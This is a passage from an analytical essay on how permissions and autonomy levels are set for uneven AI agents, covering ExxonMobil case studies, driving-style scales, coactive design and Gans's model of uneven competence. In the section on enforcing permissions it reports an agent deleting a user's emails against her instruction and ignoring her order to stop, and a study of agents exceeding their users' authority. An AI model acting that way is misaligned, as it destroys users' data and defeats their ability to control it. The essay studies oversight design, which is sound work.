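ExxonMobil applied this to a system that repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. An employee can ask it to "find and fix data gaps". A supervising agent passes the request to one agent that finds the gaps, another that reads the logs to work out the cause, and another that starts a job to fill in the missing data. Each of these agents is at C3, but together they turn a goal into a plan and carry it out, so the reviewers rated the whole system C4.

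They allowed it only A3. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data, waste computing power or introduce errors that nobody notices. A person therefore monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. Zheng and colleagues think A3 is safe enough because people can check the results against reliable records, each agent reasons for only three or four steps, and repairs are reversible. Reversibility doesn't help with unnoticed errors, though, because people can reverse only the errors they find. The company could also run the system at A2, where it would only recommend repairs, and raise its permission later without rating its capability again.

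A second ExxonMobil system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It is rated C3 but only gives advice, at A2. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and an engineer can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues say both deployments show that the framework manages risk effectively. They report no error rates or incidents for either system, so the cases show how the procedure works but not how much harm it prevents.

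### What permission can do without a measure of competence

The best argument for these schemes is that people can set, check and withdraw a permission even when they understand an agent's abilities poorly. Companies already do this with employees. A new accountant may be competent to approve a large payment but still need a manager's signature, and the manager doesn't have to work out which payments the accountant would get wrong.

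This works because people often know what an action could cost better than they know whether the agent will get it right. A check on the research assistant's work was worth making when $(1-p)L > c$, that is, when the chance of an error times its cost exceeded the cost of checking. That chance can't exceed 1, so if

$$L \le c$$

a check isn't worth making however unreliable the agent is. An agent can overwrite scratch files freely if restoring one takes less time than reading a request for approval. At the other extreme, suppose that wrongly deleting a customer database would cost 1,000 hours of work and a check takes six minutes. The check is worth making unless the agent is right more than 9,999 times in 10,000, and hardly anyone could show that for an unfamiliar task. In both cases, a developer can set the permission sensibly without knowing $p$.

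Reversibility is a useful guide to $L$. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts Feng and colleagues' levels, treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorizes it. For example, a deleted file with no backup can't be recovered, whether or not a person approved the deletion.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before submitting a workflow or writing anywhere else in the user's home folder. One reason is that an agent might otherwise change the settings that hold its own permissions.

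Permission can also depend on where a system works. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, notes that a robot able to work alone in a warehouse isn't automatically authorized to do so in a care home, though its abilities are the same in both. Under ARC, robots would earn higher levels through supervised hours in which people rarely needed to step in. This is sensible, but it again relies on average performance, and a robot could build up a good record without meeting the situation it handles badly.

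Withdrawing a permission can be as simple as changing a setting, without retraining or retesting the model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can switch permission modes during a session with a keyboard shortcut, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. By contrast, finding and fixing the weakness that caused a mistake could take months.

All this assumes that something outside the model enforces the permission. On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The agent had followed this workflow for weeks on a test inbox, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent apparently lost her instruction when it condensed the mail to fit its working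 memory. It started deleting emails and kept going when she told it to stop.

In Feng and colleagues' terms, Yue had assigned herself the role of approver, but the agent could still delete her mail. A permission written only in a prompt depends on the model remembering and following it, and models can be uneven at that too. If Yue's email account had blocked deletion, her mail would have been safe even if the agent forgot the instruction. SmarterArticles also reports a study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded their users' authority in 19.2% of thousands of test runs.

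### How uneven competence returns

Between the extremes, a developer needs to know how reliable the agent is. For the research assistant, checking was worthwhile when the chance of error was above 2%. For an agent that repairs data, the chance of error may be well below such a threshold on one repair and well above it on another that looks the same.

ExxonMobil's ceiling doesn't help with this, because the capability levels describe what a system can do, not how reliably it does it. Suppose the data system almost always diagnoses a broken sensor correctly but often misreads logs from the week the clocks change. It can plan and complete the whole job in both cases, so both get a C4 rating and a ceiling of A4. A supervisor has a chance to catch the bad repairs at A3, but nobody approves individual repairs at A4. The protection in ExxonMobil's case therefore came from the risk assessment, not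 the capability rating.

The ceiling can also be too low. A spam filter is a pattern recognition program, so it would presumably be C1 and could act only when a person called it, but spam filters have sorted mail unattended for decades. Feng and colleagues' view that a limited system can have a lot of autonomy on a simple task is more convincing here.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that permissions could vary by task, with some of the oil field system's reversible tasks moving up to A3 as tools for checking them improve, while the rest stay at A2. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, similarly asks what level each task deserves and what verification would justify it. Setting levels by task helps when the unreliable cases form a recognizable type of task, but not when reliability differs between two logs that look alike.

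Choosing one of Feng and colleagues' user roles requires similar knowledge. They recommend the collaborator role when an agent can't reliably do certain kinds of task, and imagine a user who knows the agent's strengths and weaknesses and divides up the work accordingly. The user of an uneven system often lacks this knowledge, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that learning to delegate well may take time. A developer who has to choose a role beforehand can be cautious and involve the user more, but the user will then spend time on work the agent would have done correctly.

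From Level 3 upward, much depends on the agent's judgment about when to involve the user. Feng and colleagues list two open questions, which are when an agent should consult the user and how it can recognize a consequential action. Suppose an agent would get 10 of 100 steps wrong, and it asks for help before five of those and before 10 steps it would have got right. The user answers 15 questions, and five errors still go through unreviewed. Telling the agent to ask more often may only add questions about difficult steps it would get right, because it hasn't recognized the other five steps as likely errors.

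Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that Claude can roughly judge how difficult a task is, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. When users interrupted Claude, 32% of the time it was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In at least some of those cases, Claude presumably carried on when it should have asked.

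Users can take this judgment away from the agent by writing rules in advance, but it is hard to write a rule against an action they haven't thought of. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote such rules with people who approved an agent's actions one at a time. In an initial sample of 94 participants, the rule writers blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, but the main sample gave a similar result.

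### Scales modeled on the driving levels

Other recent scales keep capability and authority together. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents*, adapt the SAE driving levels to AI systems that manage, prepare and analyze data. They say that their scale "explicitly links autonomy, capability, and responsibility":

| Level | What the data agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Everything |
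| L1 | Answers questions and suggests code | Carry out and verify every suggestion |
| L2 | Uses tools to carry out particular procedures | Design the overall process |
| L3 | Designs and runs the whole process | Supervise |
| L4 | Finds problems and fixes them without instructions | No supervision needed |
| L5 | Invents new methods | No involvement needed |

This scale maps research progress reasonably well, and it may help buyers question a vendor who calls a simple chatbot an "AI data scientist". It works less well for assigning oversight. ExxonMobil's data system would be at about L3 as the company runs it. If the company let it only recommend repairs, the system would still inspect the data and plan the whole job, as at L3, but people would carry out every suggestion, as at L1. No single level on this scale describes that arrangement, which is C4 at A2 in the two-scale scheme.

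The top of the scale has a different problem. People stop supervising at L4, and L5 adds inventiveness, so a data agent that invented new methods but needed constant supervision would have no place on the scale. Luo and colleagues also define L4 by its high reliability without tying it to an operating domain. A Level 4 claim about a car can be checked because it is tied to such a domain.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of autonomy for medical agents, drawing on driving and surgical robotics. At Level 1, the agent assists and a clinician confirms every decision. At Level 2, it divides up a task and uses tools by itself, but a clinician reviews the output before acting on it. At Level 3, it runs a whole process, from checking the quality of a scan to scheduling the follow-up, and calls in a person only for exceptions.

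Zhu and colleagues judge that no current system fully reaches Level 3. On a scale that combines ability with authority, this could mean either that the systems aren't good enough or that regulators and hospitals haven't let them try. A hospital would respond to the first problem with more development and to the second perhaps with a supervised trial. The exceptions at Level 3 also require the agent, or another monitor, to recognize cases the agent can't handle.

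### How much autonomy people grant

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 widely used agents based on public documents, without testing how they behave. Its website places chat agents at Levels 1 to 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, and browser agents, which operate websites for their users, at Levels 4 and 5. Companies typically set up business agents at Level 1 or 2, but once set up, the agents often run at Levels 3 to 5, triggered by events with no person involved. A product label would therefore leave out much of what matters, because the same agent can run at several levels depending on who is using it and when.

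Anthropic's study covers what users did, mostly in software engineering. Newer users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users might also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

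Users who approve nothing in advance, but interrupt to correct the work and then let it continue, don't fit any of the five roles well. They resemble observers, but an observer has only an off switch.

The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users' trust and choice of tasks. That supports Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy can change separately from capability. Anthropic adds that the model, the user and the product all affect how independently an agent works, so the developer doesn't set autonomy alone.

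Users don't necessarily grant the most autonomy where an agent is most reliable. Among actions Claude took through Anthropic's developer interface, people had some involvement in 87% of those on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise less on the work where mistakes are probably more likely. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, so a rule requiring approval for those alone would stop an agent about once in 125 actions. But Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers' systems did with them.

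By summer, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission prompts or told it not to ask again about a command, according to an Anthropic finding reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. Users rejected only 3% of the requests they saw, but 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval. People may engage more when an agent consults them about a whole plan, though plans may also contain more to disagree with.

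On August 14, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). In this mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. The user can still return to manual approval, but by default the decision to stop an action now depends on the second model's competence.

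## The case for giving up levels, and the replies

The schemes for cars, aircraft and agents all keep levels of some kind, but several researchers who study how people work with automation would drop them. Much of the argument took place in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarizes. David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop one of the best-known scales, opened the issue by reviewing the criticisms and defending a refined version of levels, and other specialists replied.

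### Levels as predictions

A designer choosing a level of automation needs to know how well people will perform with it. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that levels have never given designers this information for complex work. They draw on twenty years of simulator studies of process control, in which models based on levels were poor predictors of operators' performance.

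Jamieson and Skraaning begin with Harold Price's 1985 warning that designers who wanted to predict performance from a division of tasks between people and machines would need large amounts of data on people, calibrated to each new design. Price thought the data did not exist and probably never would. Three decades later, Jamieson and Skraaning find that the data are still missing. They also doubt that the experiments usually cited in support of levels, mostly done with students, apply to complex work. They see no systematic flaw in the research methods, so they suspect that the concept of levels is at fault.

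This inference is weaker than it sounds, because if the data never existed, their absence could explain the poor predictions just as well as a bad concept could. Jamieson and Skraaning partly concede this. In their conclusion, they treat the two explanations as equally likely and ask colleagues only to consider rejecting levels.

They also report that some engineers who tried levels found no use for them. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, Clinton Chapman of the oilfield company Schlumberger presented two well-known scales that a technical group had been reviewing for five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone there found levels useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked if he had understood correctly, Chapman said that levels were not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. Silence at one workshop is weak evidence, but the airlines that gave up cockpit levels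 had reached a similar view. In process plants, Jamieson and Skraaning found that controllers, scripts and safety devices work in so many combinations that assigning each one a level is guesswork.

Sheridan, who helped create the original scale, partly agrees with the critics. His book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that the 1978 report was never meant to guide system design. In the special issue, he wrote that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective".

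Prediction is a problem for all automation, but it is worse for uneven systems because success on one case is a poor guide to the next. Engineers can at least test a plant controller and expect it to behave the same way under the same conditions.

### The work that levels leave out

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a machine can't take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. The acronym refers to lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argue that a tally of who does what leaves out automation's main effects, and that designers should instead ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

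For example, a researcher who hands over the reading of 200 drug trials is left with a different job, which is checking a table of figures from papers they haven't read. The four-stage model from aviation partly allows for this, because its designers judge each arrangement by its effects on workload, attention and skill. The ten-level list doesn't, so the objection is stronger against it.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues similarly argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that levels neglect interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other during shared work. Their later paper, *Coactive Design* (2014), gives the example of a guide dog. A blind person relies on the dog to get around safely, but now needs to tell it where to go. A coding agent also creates new work. The programmer no longer has to write the code, but has to explain what it is for and review unfamiliar code. A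 level that records only who writes the code leaves out both jobs.

The harshest criticism of the driving levels comes from Canellas and Haga (2020). *Unsafe At Any Level* discusses the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga reply that such crashes were foreseeable, because researchers had long known that people are bad at monitoring automation. They consider the levels themselves "a larger failed system" and call the vehicle designs and the deaths symptoms of it.

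They compare Level 2 to a team of two in which only one person has the instructions. The other must be ready to finish the assignment without notice and takes all the blame if it fails. They call this "leftover allocation", in which engineers automate whatever they can and assume a person will do the rest.

Canellas and Haga say that the levels focus on what the automation can do and ignore teamwork. That is true of the names, such as "partial driving automation", but the definition of Level 2, which they quote, also lists the driver's duties. Their real complaint is that people can't perform those duties well, and removing the level number would not make them easier. The standard says it "imposes no requirements", so responsibility for allowing designs that depend on those duties lies more with regulators and carmakers than with the vocabulary.

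Leftover tasks are a more serious problem with uneven AI. A driver's leftover tasks are at least partly known, since the manufacturer can state in the manual that the car doesn't stop for red lights. With a language model, the user's leftover task is to catch its mistakes, and nobody can list those mistakes in advance.

### Control and automation on separate scales

A single scale from manual to automatic implies that people lose control whenever automation increases. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects this trade-off, which he admits to having repeated in his own writing. He puts human control on one axis and automation on the other:

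| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | Surgical robots that help a surgeon cut more precisely |
| Low human control | Mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers |

Airbags need high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene. For complex, poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman thinks designers should aim for both high automation and high human control.

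He also quotes a 2012 report from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The board found levels of autonomy attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for a development roadmap. The board was judging their use in planning research, so its finding doesn't settle whether levels can help a regulator classify a finished product.

The surgical robot is a good argument against giving a whole system one number. Sheridan and Verplank's scale was about a single decision, so the example doesn't refute it. The surgeon decides where to cut, and the machine works out how to turn a hand movement into a smaller, steadier one. Each decision can be placed separately on their scale, and the system can combine high human control with high automation because it includes both decisions. Shneiderman's case supports setting a separate level for each function at least as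 well as it supports abandoning levels.

His argument is mostly about automation in general, and uneven competence adds little to it. He would let computers take over as conditions become standard, like those in an elevator shaft, and keep people in control of varied and poorly understood work. Much of what people ask language models to do is varied and poorly understood, so by his argument people should stay in control of it, but a control helps only if the user knows when to use it.

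Critics of levels also disagree with each other. Shneiderman denies that computers are "teammates" or "co-active partners", and cites Johnson and colleagues as holding the opposite view. The two sides differ less in practice than in wording, since both want people to be able to see what a machine is doing and redirect it.

### Coactive design

Coactive design, the main alternative to levels, is a method for working out how a person and a machine will rely on each other in a particular task. Johnson and colleagues developed it for robots. It has six steps:

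1. Designers divide the task into subtasks and list the capacities each one requires. A capacity can be knowledge, a skill or a resource such as battery power.
2. They list the possible teams, with one party performing each subtask and the others supporting it.
3. They rate each party's ability to perform and to support, using four colors.
4. They look for places where one party can make up for another's weakness, or where both can do the job and having a choice would help.
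5. For each form of help they want to allow, they work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.
6. They build displays and controls that meet those requirements, and check whether any change has caused trouble elsewhere.

The colors mean different things for the two roles:

| Color | Party performing the subtask | Party supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
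| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Has to help |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

Johnson and colleagues explain the fifth step with a robot that Terrence Fong designed. The robot could steer around obstacles but couldn't always tell whether an obstacle was passable. A person could help only if they could see the obstacle (observability) and their answer changed what the robot did (directability). The robot also had to reliably ask for help before going on (predictability). Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question whenever the robot was uncertain.

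The method had a tougher test in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, it had to walk to a hose, pick it up and attach it to a spigot. Johnson's team, from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, analyzed this part by part:

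| Capacity | Robot | Operator | What the team built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the hose | Can't | Can easily | A virtual hose that the operator drags into place on a 3D model |
| Plan footsteps to the hose | Can, if it knows where the hose is | Can supply and correct the position | A planner that uses the virtual hose |
| Take the steps without falling | Can | Can hardly help, because of the delay | A more reliable walking program |
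| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Controls for both, and a preview that turns red if the arm can't reach |
| Check the grip | Can't | Can, from the right angle | A view that the operator can move around |

The footsteps show why one level for "walking" would have been of little use. The robot planned its own steps, but a person had to tell it where the hose was. The operator could move the virtual hose whenever the robot's estimate of its position drifted. The operator could do almost nothing to help the robot balance once it was moving, so the team put a lot of work into the walking program.

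The analysis also explained why the team's attempt to automate the grasp by replaying a recording of a successful one had often failed. The robot couldn't check its own grip, and the recording gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then played the script one step at a time, which let the operator see a problem coming but not fix it. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. The team ran 50 scripts during the contest's five hose tasks. Half needed no intervention, and eight failed, but the team recovered each time.

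The team placed first of 26 with 52 points out of 60, and the runners-up had 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, so steadier walking probably doesn't explain the gap. More skillful operators could explain it, and a contest can't separate the effect of their skill from that of the design method. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have invented the same tools without the method.

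### Coactive design for an uneven AI system

Coactive design suits uneven competence because it never averages strengths and weaknesses. A robot that walks well but can't recognize a hose has a green entry and a red one in its table, and the designers have to deal with the red one. A table for the medical team's research assistant would have a green entry for searching and yellow ones for copying figures and judging trials.

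But one color can't describe unevenness within a capacity, just as one level couldn't describe it within a stage of the aviation model. An assistant that copies 99% of tables correctly and one that copies 60% correctly are both yellow.

The method also relies on predictability, which can mean two things. The colored preview of the robot's arm made its next movement predictable, and designers can do the same for a coding agent by showing each edit before the agent makes it. Fong's robot had to be predictable in a harder way, by asking for help when it was likely to be wrong, which an uneven AI system often can't do. If the research assistant displays the row it is about to add, the user will know what it is going to do but not that the columns are swapped.

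Even so, designers can make mistakes easier to find. For the medical team, a six-minute check against a five-hour error put the threshold for checking a paper at 2%. Suppose the assistant showed a picture of the original table with the two copied numbers and their column headings highlighted, and this cut the check to one minute. The threshold would fall to

$$\frac{c}{L} = \frac{1}{300} \approx 0.3\%$$

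and checking all 200 papers would take under three and a half hours instead of 20. The team still wouldn't know which papers were wrong, but it could afford to look at all of them. This is probably the most useful thing coactive design offers for an uneven system, and nothing in a level would prompt a designer to think of it.

Watching an AI system for errors works only when a person can recognize the error on sight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) points out that even the developers of a complex program often don't understand the effects of a code change, so watching a model make one isn't meaningful oversight, though tests can help. The paper also cites a basic result of control theory, that controlling a system requires knowing how it works and getting enough feedback from it. Better displays provide more feedback, but the person still has to understand it.

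In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) extend the case for teamwork to AI and argue that teamwork should influence which capabilities researchers build. For language models, the most valuable capability might be requesting help at the right times, which would provide the predictability that the method now lacks.

### The replies from Kaber, Wickens and Endsley

Kaber's first defense is that levels are "handy". Jamieson and Skraaning ask how handy a model can be if it predicts badly, which is a fair question for anyone designing a nuclear control room. But a list of levels can be useful without predicting anything, because it reminds designers of options they might not have considered. Kaber seems to have moved toward this more modest claim. In his 2019 slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, he recommends the original kind of levels for the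 concept stage, when designers are looking for feasible ways to divide the work, and coactive design for the later stages of detailed design and testing.

He also argues that researchers can refine levels by describing how each driving level affects the driver's performance, workload and awareness in both normal and abnormal conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will improve the predictions, and warn that adding hierarchies and changing levels with the situation could produce a description of many unique cases instead of general guidance. Their warning applies especially to uneven AI, where the cases that matter may be individual documents. A level that specifies what the driver must notice and do in each condition also starts to resemble a row in a coactive design table.

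Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends a different refinement, which combines stages and levels into an overall degree of automation. In his model, more automation tends to help while the machine works and to hurt when it fails. He argues that simplifying some parts of this trade-off model and elaborating others can answer some of Kaber's concerns. Even a rough version would be useful to a designer if it held up in complex work. But the model depends on a difference between normal operation and failure, which uneven systems blur. When the research assistant swaps two columns, it appears to be working normally, so nobody knows to take over.

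Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness, keeps levels but gives them a smaller role. In her model of how people oversee autonomous systems, outlined in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, the level is one of several design choices, along with which functions to automate, when to automate them, and what the interface shows. Kaber summarizes her position as saying that levels have some use but designers need a model that covers more factors. Her reply is the most convincing because it keeps the level as a description of who does what, while accepting that it can't determine how well people will perform. It leaves open how a designer should set the other factors when the system's reliability varies from case to case.

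Finally, Kaber argues that nobody should discard levels without a suitable replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that critics can be right about a theory without having a better one, and that clinging to the old theory impedes the search for a better one. They are right about levels as a scientific theory, but people also use levels to classify products, and the alternatives don't do that. A coactive design table covers one team doing one task, so an insurer couldn't use two carmakers' tables to compare their cars. Mary Cummings, another contributor to the special issue, rejected levels as a design tool but, according to Kaber, still accepted that they are useful for classifying systems.

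## Can the limits of a system's competence be known in advance?

Setting an operating domain, or a separate level of automation for each function, requires knowing roughly where a system is reliable. Selective delegation requires more detailed knowledge, because the user has to know which individual cases to hand over. If nobody can know this in advance, people can only adjust levels and domains after each failure, as California did with Waymo.

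### Gans's model of an uneven system

In his January 2026 paper, Gans models mathematically what happens to users who don't know in advance where an AI system is competent. He places all possible tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task $x$ is a number, $Y(x)$. The answers follow a Brownian motion along the line, a random path in which the variance of the difference between two answers equals the distance between their tasks. Neighboring tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but the path is so rough that even a small step can change the answer noticeably.

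The system has the right answer at certain points on the line, which Gans calls knowledge points. They lie at random, with an average of $\lambda$ per unit of length. For a task between two of them, at $a$ and $b$, the system has to estimate. The answer at $a$ is a guide to the answer at $x$ with an error variance of $x-a$, and the answer at $b$ is a guide with an error variance of $b-x$. The best estimate gives more weight to the nearer point, which amounts to drawing a straight line between the two known answers. Its expected squared error is

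$$\sigma^2(x) = \left(\frac{1}{x-a} + \frac{1}{b-x}\right)^{-1} = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The error is zero at a knowledge point and greatest halfway between two. Over a whole gap of length $X$, it averages $X/6$.

The gaps have an average length of $1/\lambda$, but a random task is likelier to fall in a long gap than a short one, because long gaps cover more of the line. Weighting each gap by its own length gives the average gap $X^*$ that a task falls in:

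$$E[X^*] = \frac{E[X^2]}{E[X]} = \frac{2/\lambda^2}{1/\lambda} = \frac{2}{\lambda}$$

The expected error on a random task is therefore

$$\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{2}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{3\lambda}$$

which is twice the $1/(6\lambda)$ that the average gap suggests. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Bus passengers meet it too, because someone who turns up at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long interval between buses than a short one.

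Gans illustrates the effect with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 meters long, and whose planks sag more on the longer spans. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 meters. But a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ meters}$$

A company that tolerates an average of up to 6 meters would approve the bridge based on the engineer's figure but reject it based on the walker's. A benchmark has the same flaw as the engineer's figure if it tests every topic equally, regardless of how much of people's work involves each one. A manager can then buy a system because of its benchmark scores, and the staff who use it can find that it performs worse than it did on the benchmark, even though neither misjudged what they saw.

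### What scaling and calibration change

If the builders double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 meters and the walker's average falls to 3.4. Every span is half as long, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones, and the walker's average is still 36% above the engineer's. Gans treats scaling (giving a system more data and computing power) as an increase in $\lambda$, which shortens the gaps and lowers the expected error. But the standard deviation of the gap lengths still equals their average. This could explain why systems still surprise their users even as they improve on benchmarks.

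Developers can make a system's competence less uneven by working on its largest gaps. Suppose the builders can add only one pylon to each 10-meter stretch, which has an 8-meter span and a 2-meter span. Putting it in the middle of the 8-meter span lowers the walker's average, which weights each span by its length, from 6.8 meters to 3.6, almost as good as doubling the pylons. Putting it in the middle of the 2-meter span lowers that average only to 6.6. The engineer's average, which counts every span equally, is 3.3 meters in both cases, so a developer who wants a better benchmark score has no particular reason to look for the worst gap.

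Users can also do better without any change to the system, if they can see how reliable it is on the task at hand. Gans calls this calibration. He sets the value of using the system on a task at

$$U(x) = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2(x)}{q}$$

where $q$ is the largest expected error at which the output is still worth having, and doing without the system is worth 0. A user who can't see $\sigma^2(x)$ has to use the system for everything or nothing, and breaks even when $q = 1/(3\lambda)$. At that break-even point, his formulas imply that a user who could see the error on every task would hand over about 60% of tasks and gain about a third of the value of a perfect system.

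The map adds less value as the system improves. If $\lambda$ doubles, a user without a map gets half the value of a perfect system, and the map raises that only to about 55%. But this comparison assumes the stakes stay the same. People tend to give better systems more consequential work, where they tolerate less error, so they may well stay in the range where a map matters.

### Why users learn the map slowly

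Most users have to build the map themselves, by trying tasks and checking the results. Gans models this as learning a landscape from noisy measurements, in which each check also reveals something about similar tasks. After $t$ checks, the uncertainty $m_t$ at the least familiar point satisfies

$$m_t \le \frac{4\,\sigma_n^2\,\gamma_t}{t - t_0}$$

Here $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise in the feedback, $\gamma_t$ is the most that $t$ checks could reveal about the landscape, and $t_0$ is the number of early checks needed to reduce the uncertainty to the noise level.

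How quickly $m_t$ falls depends on how rough the landscape is and on the number of ways, $d$, in which tasks can differ. If reliability varies smoothly, the limit falls almost in proportion to the number of checks. If it is as rough as a Brownian motion, the limit shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/(1+d)}$, so halving it takes $2^{1+d}$ times as many checks. That is 4 times as many when tasks differ in one way and 64 times as many when they differ in five. Someone who uses an assistant to fill in one standard form can therefore learn its weak spots fairly soon, while someone who asks it for all kinds of help may never do so. (Gans calls the formula a "speed limit", but strictly it limits how much uncertainty can remain, so a user might learn faster.)

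The formula also assumes that users test the tasks they are least sure of, which few people will do with a patient's treatment or a customer's money. They are more likely to avoid a kind of task after a bad experience. If a new version then fixes the weakness, they never find out. Gans assumes here that a new version is no worse than the old one on any task. Without that assumption, users relying on an old map would also trust the new version on tasks where it had become worse.

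### How far to trust the model

Gans did not fit the model to data, so its factor of two is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. The formulas assume that tasks lie on a line, that every answer is a number, and that the answers are equally hard to extrapolate everywhere. They also assume that knowledge points are equally dense along the line and that the system makes the best possible use of them. Gans argues that the bias toward large gaps remains when tasks vary in many ways, although the exact error formula no longer holds.

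The model's most important assumption is that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. Training text is presumably densest on subjects that people write about often, and people probably ask about those subjects often too. If so, a typical question falls in a short gap more often than it would in the model, and a benchmark full of obscure questions could understate how well a system answers its users' questions.

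The claim that scaling leaves relative unevenness unchanged also needs testing. If it is true, the spread should grow in proportion to the average, so faster growth would contradict it. Mathur and colleagues found a wider spread among stronger models, but their result can't test this claim because they counted scientific ideas, not errors.

### How people guess where a system will succeed

According to Gans's summary, the 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. A consultant who recognized the tasks that the AI did badly could have ignored it on those tasks and done as well as someone without it. So at least some of the consultants either didn't recognize those tasks or let the AI's answer sway them anyway. The AI in the experiment is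 long out of date, but the evidence about people's judgment will probably stay relevant for longer.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured that judgment directly. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to reasoning puzzles.

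For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. When people did revise their estimates, they followed a pattern that a small language model could partly learn from their judgments. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, the model ranked the first as more likely to do so 81% of the time. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

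These habits can fail badly on language models. People who saw Meta's Llama 2 work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. The model also correctly tracked soccer players who swapped positions in one problem, then failed on another with almost the same wording.

A more capable system can serve its users worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine a system that can do only arithmetic, and whose users know this. A second system can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. It is at least as good as the first on every question, but its users reasonably assume that anything able to do multivariable calculus can also do single-variable calculus, so they use it for all three subjects. If they ask equal numbers of questions about each, a third of the answers are wrong, whereas users of the first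 system ask only about arithmetic and get no wrong answers.

Vafa and colleagues then compared the real answers of eight language models with people's expectations, which they simulated with their trained model. When a wrong answer and a missed right answer counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, so that a sensible user would need 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and the far weaker Alpaca came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence.

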